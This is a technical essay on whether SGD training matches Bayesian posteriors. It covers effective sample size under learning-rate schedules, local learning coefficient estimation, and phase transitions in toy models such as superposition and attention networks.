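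The equivalent n is also too small early in the run, because the estimate still depends on its starting point. The table assumes a start at distance 1 from the true mean.

| Examples processed with η = 0.01 | Plain average with the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 examples |
| 100 | 7 examples |
| 200 | 44 examples |
| 500 | 197 examples |
| 10,000 | 199 examples |

For the running mean, the filter argument's formulas still hold if one replaces t with this effective sample size, which the learning-rate schedule determines. With a step of 1/√t, the effective n is about 2√t, or 2,000 after a million examples, and the cumulative excess loss is about 500 nats, compared with 7 for the exact filter. With a step of 2/(t + 2), the effective n is about ¾t, and the cumulative excess loss grows like (2/3) log t instead of the exact filter's (1/2) log t. If a run holds the step at 0.01 and then lowers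 it linearly to zero over its last 10,000 examples, the effective n rises from 199 to about 2,260.

The substitution changes whether and when the predicted switch between the two competing solutions happens. If the running-mean calculation carried over to a network, n would never reach 117,000 with a constant step above about 0.00002, so the switch would never happen. With a step of 1/√t, it would happen after about 3.4 billion examples.

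The calculation probably does not carry over to a model with several weights. There, plain SGD with learning rate r behaves in a direction of curvature h like the running mean with η = rh. With r = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 has an effective n of 199, and the influence of its starting value shrinks by a factor of e every 100 steps. A direction of curvature 0.01 eventually reaches an effective n of 19,999, but the same shrinkage takes 10,000 steps, so no single n describes both directions. Natural gradient would equalise the directions, but in a singular network some directions have no curvature, and their effective n is undefined.

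### Waiting for SGD to settle

SGD with a constant learning rate first approaches an optimum and then fluctuates around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat the fluctuations as samples from an approximate posterior. Their dataset is fixed at N examples, and each step draws S of them at random. They make four assumptions near the optimum:

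- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C, measured for a single example, is constant.
- The learning rate ε is small enough to treat training as a continuous process.
- The loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

The weights then have a Gaussian long-run distribution. With D weights, the learning rate that brings this distribution closest to the posterior, in the Kullback-Leibler sense, is

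ε = 2SD / (N · trace of C)

At this rate, the training loss exceeds its minimum by D/(2N) on average, the same as under the posterior. Solving for N gives an effective sample size for any learning rate. For the running mean with ε = 0.01, it is 200 rather than 199 because of the continuous-time approximation.

SGD's long-run distribution can have the same average loss as the posterior but a different shape. If the model is correct, C equals the curvature matrix, and the long-run distribution has the same variance, ε/(2S), in every direction. Take two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.01, one example per step and ε = 0.01. The best-matching N is 396, and SGD has a variance of 0.005 in both directions. The posterior's variances are 0.0025 and 0.25, so SGD's variance is twice the posterior's in the first direction and one-fiftieth of it in the second.

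Multiplying the gradient by (2S/N)C⁻¹ removes the mismatch under the four assumptions. Mandt and colleagues tested this on a linear regression with eight features and 45,730 protein measurements. The divergence from the posterior was 1,001 nats for plain SGD, 678 with a diagonal matrix in place of C⁻¹, and 1.8 with the full matrix. As with the Kalman filters, most of the error came from dropping correlations.

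A single pass is too short for the equilibrium argument to apply, even in one dimension. At the learning rate whose fluctuations best match the posterior, one pass of N steps shrinks the initial error by a factor of only e², about 7.4. If N is 10,000, a run that starts at distance 1 from the optimum ends its first pass at distance 0.135, or 13.5 posterior standard deviations away. It needs about 2.3 passes to come within one standard deviation, or about 3.5 if there are a million examples. A larger learning rate would shrink the error faster, but the fluctuations would then match the posterior for fewer examples.

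A stream of fresh examples also changes the centre of the weight distribution. With a fixed dataset, the weights fluctuate around the optimum for those N examples, which is also where the posterior is centred. A single pass has no fixed training loss, and the weights fluctuate around the best parameter for the source of the examples.

Averaging the iterates can recover some of the lost information. Once SGD no longer depends on its starting point, the average of T successive iterates has a covariance of about A⁻¹/(TS) at any learning rate, where A is the curvature matrix and S is the minibatch size. The effective sample size is then close to the number of examples in the average. Mandt and colleagues argue that no stochastic-gradient sampler can produce more than one independent posterior draw per pass without extra knowledge about the noise. They show that averaging over one pass produces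 approximately one such draw when the dataset is large compared with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Lee and colleagues found averaged SGD badly biased in regressions where the largest input variance was 100 times the smallest.

### Long runs near degenerate minima

Neural networks violate the assumption of positive curvature. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) instead models late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the learning coefficient describing the material's local geometry. If the process reaches a steady state near one solution, the density of the weights there is proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the average loss on a fixed sample of m examples and D now measures how strongly noise spreads the weights. Apart from its prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−mL). SGD's local distribution is therefore a tempered posterior,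 meaning that the log-likelihood is multiplied by a constant, and its effective sample size is 1/D instead of m.

The theory does not fix the value of 1/D, because the formula for D includes a length scale that the researcher chooses. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the formula as a scaling law, not an exact relation. The result also requires D to be nearly the same in every direction. They argue that this holds late in training with large batches, but in the quadratic example above, the noise was proportional to the curvature, so the distribution was round, not tempered.

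Training may also take very long to reach the steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that late in training the weights travel a distance proportional to t^(1/ν), where t is training time and ν is at least 2. If ν is 4, moving twice as far takes 16 times as long. They report experiments that agree with the steady-state result, but these used long runs on a fixed sample.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how the weights move after they reach a set of equally good solutions. The model is gradient descent on a fixed dataset, with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate η. Larsson divides the set of solutions into regions by λ and multiplicity. In the limiting motion, the weights move randomly within a region until they reach a more singular one, with a lower λ or an equal λ and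 a higher multiplicity, and then stay there. For the loss a²b², the solutions form a cross, and a point on one arm drifts towards the centre at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from it, then stops there. This takes on the order of 1/η² steps. In the limiting model, the median time to reach the centre from distance 1 is about 3,600 steps for η = 0.01.

A Bayesian posterior also concentrates on the most singular solutions, so this is a reason to expect SGD and the posterior to favor similar solutions. But Larsson starts the weights on the set of solutions, does not prove that the actual process converges to the limit, and leaves open how to connect these fixed-sample results with large-sample theory.

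The noise in plain SGD also has a different form. In the two-weight network that predicts ab, a step with prediction error r multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². With unit noise, a² − b² therefore shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 every 1/η² examples, even in a single pass. This drift moves the weights to the crossing if the true product is 0, as in Larsson's model, and to a = b if it is 2, even though every point on the curve ab = 2 has the same λ and the exact posterior stays spread along it.

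### A posterior around one checkpoint

Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others avoid the question of whether SGD samples from a posterior. They take a checkpoint w*, a saved setting of the weights, and build a posterior around it. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the local Bayesian model of the checkpoint. Its density is proportional to

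exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n examples, β scales the likelihood, and γ sets the strength of a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint. Researchers draw samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to small gradient steps. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in the local learning coefficient during training coincide with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour.

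To estimate this coefficient, one sets β = 1/log n and measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights move from the checkpoint to the samples:

estimated λ = n · (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)) / log n

For one weight with curvature h and a very weak prior, the samples have variance log n/(nh). The average loss rises by log n/(2n), so the estimate is ½ regardless of h. A completely flat direction adds nothing to the estimate.

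*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compares such estimates with known theoretical values in 299 deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 weights. Each estimate took 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps. The right SGLD step size differed between models and between neighbourhoods in weight space. Mandt and colleagues show that SGLD with a constant learning rate overestimates the posterior covariance, so too large a step biases the result in a known direction.

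In this method, n is chosen to set the resolution of the estimate and need not equal the number of examples the network has seen. For example, a direction with curvature 0.001, measured with γ = 1, adds 0.06 to the estimate for n = 1,000 and 0.49 for n = 1 million. The objection that a run's effective sample size differs from t therefore doesn't apply.

Hitchcock and colleagues give good evidence that local posteriors are useful. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on random lattices in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. They sampled from local posteriors around its checkpoints to estimate how the loss responds to the density of occupied sites, and inferred that sparser lattices make the connection rule easier to learn. They then retrained the model with more of the sparse lattices, and it learned the rule faster.

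The method doesn't show how training reached the checkpoint, because two runs that reach the same weights have the same local posterior, even if one used each example once and the other used each a thousand times. Since the prior is centred on w*, the samples also don't show how probable the region around w* was compared with distant regions.

The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of a single pass rarely is. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 along an otherwise flat direction, the samples drift toward lower loss. With n = 1,000 and γ = 1, this lowers the estimate of λ by about 2.1, which can make the estimate negative.

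### Do jumps in training have Bayesian counterparts?

One can relate training history to the posterior by comparing the order in which each moves between solutions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. The network has six biases and 12 weights, and the weights form six arrows in a plane. At many points where the loss is flat, some of the arrows form a regular polygon and the others have length zero.

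| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon when the two free energies are equal. The hexagon also has larger weights, and the standard Gaussian prior penalises them by an extra 2.75 nats, so the condition is

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

The solution is n = 601. Without the prior term it would be about 445, so constant-size terms matter at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues checked the formula by sampling the posterior for ten datasets at each n, and found that the switch occurred between n = 600 and n = 700. For this model, the asymptotic formula describes the exact posterior well at a few hundred examples.

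They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 fixed examples for 4,500 passes, starting near a square. The loss stayed on plateaus near the polygon solutions and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs contained such a jump, and none jumped from pentagon to hexagon. At n = 1,000 the free-energy formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times more probable than the pentagon, so a run that stays at the pentagon is far from the posterior for its data.

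Chen and colleagues therefore hypothesize that each jump between two solutions in training has a Bayesian counterpart, a sample size at which the posterior's preference between the same two solutions reverses. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The claim is one-way, since a Bayesian switch need not appear in training, for instance when a high barrier separates the solutions. For the jump from a square to the pentagon, the formula gives a counterpart at about n = 380. Most of the other observed jumps also had counterparts, but two were inconclusive because their sample sizes were so small that the result depended on poorly known terms.

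The hypothesis passes this test easily because, if we ignore the constant terms, any jump that lowers the loss and raises λ has a counterpart at some n. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how that n relates to the training step, so we can't use it to predict when a single-pass run should jump.

Grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise, is a harder case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies it in two-layer networks that learn modular addition. In their account, the network moves from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ, at nearly the same training loss. The generalising solution then has the lower free energy at every n, unless the constant terms reverse the order, so the jump may not correspond to any Bayesian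 switch. Cullen and colleagues expressly decline to identify sample size with training time. They use λ to rank the solutions and leave the timing of the move to optimisation dynamics.

The correspondence is clearer when researchers vary the amount of data instead of the number of steps. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculated the posterior for a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the standard form, the posterior shifts abruptly from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam on datasets of different sizes showed the same sharp drop in loss near that number. This supports using the posterior to describe the outcome of training on n examples, but it doesn't show that a single run passes through the posteriors for smaller n on the way. Lavie and colleagues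 also distinguish between which pattern the posterior favours and whether an optimiser reaches it.

Single-pass training would allow a direct test of whether an effective sample size governs the jumps, because the number of steps and the amount of data grow together. If it does, changing the learning-rate schedule should move the jumps by a predictable number of examples.

### One network or an average over many

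Even if a run matched the posterior for some known n, λ/n would describe the prediction averaged over the posterior, not the single network that training produces.

In a regular model, a single draw from the posterior predicts only modestly worse than the posterior mean or the averaged prediction. For the running mean, the latter two both have an excess loss of about 1/(2n). A single draw has 1/n, because its deviation from the posterior mean adds to the posterior mean's own error. SGD that has settled around the optimum of a fixed dataset, as in Mandt and colleagues' theory, behaves like such a draw.

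In a singular model the gap can be much larger. One example is a simplified network with one hidden unit. Its input setting selects one of 100 uncorrelated features, each with mean square 1, and its output weight a multiplies that feature. The outputs have unit noise and the true function is zero, so the network matches the true function when a = 0, whichever feature it selects. The learning coefficient is ½ for any number of features, and the averaged prediction has an excess loss of about 0.5/n.

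The maximum-likelihood setting instead uses whichever feature fits the noise best. By Watanabe's formula, its excess loss is 1/(2n) times the largest of 100 squared standard Gaussian variables. That largest value averages 7.7, so the average excess loss is about 3.8/n. With 10,000 features it is about 8/n. Averaging avoids this extra loss because the posterior spreads its probability over many features whose errors largely cancel.

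A single setting can also have lower loss than the average. In this example, a run that ends at a = 0 has no excess loss, and weight decay or early stopping could keep it close to that point. Dividing an estimate of λ at a checkpoint by the number of examples seen therefore gives neither the network's excess loss nor a bound on it.
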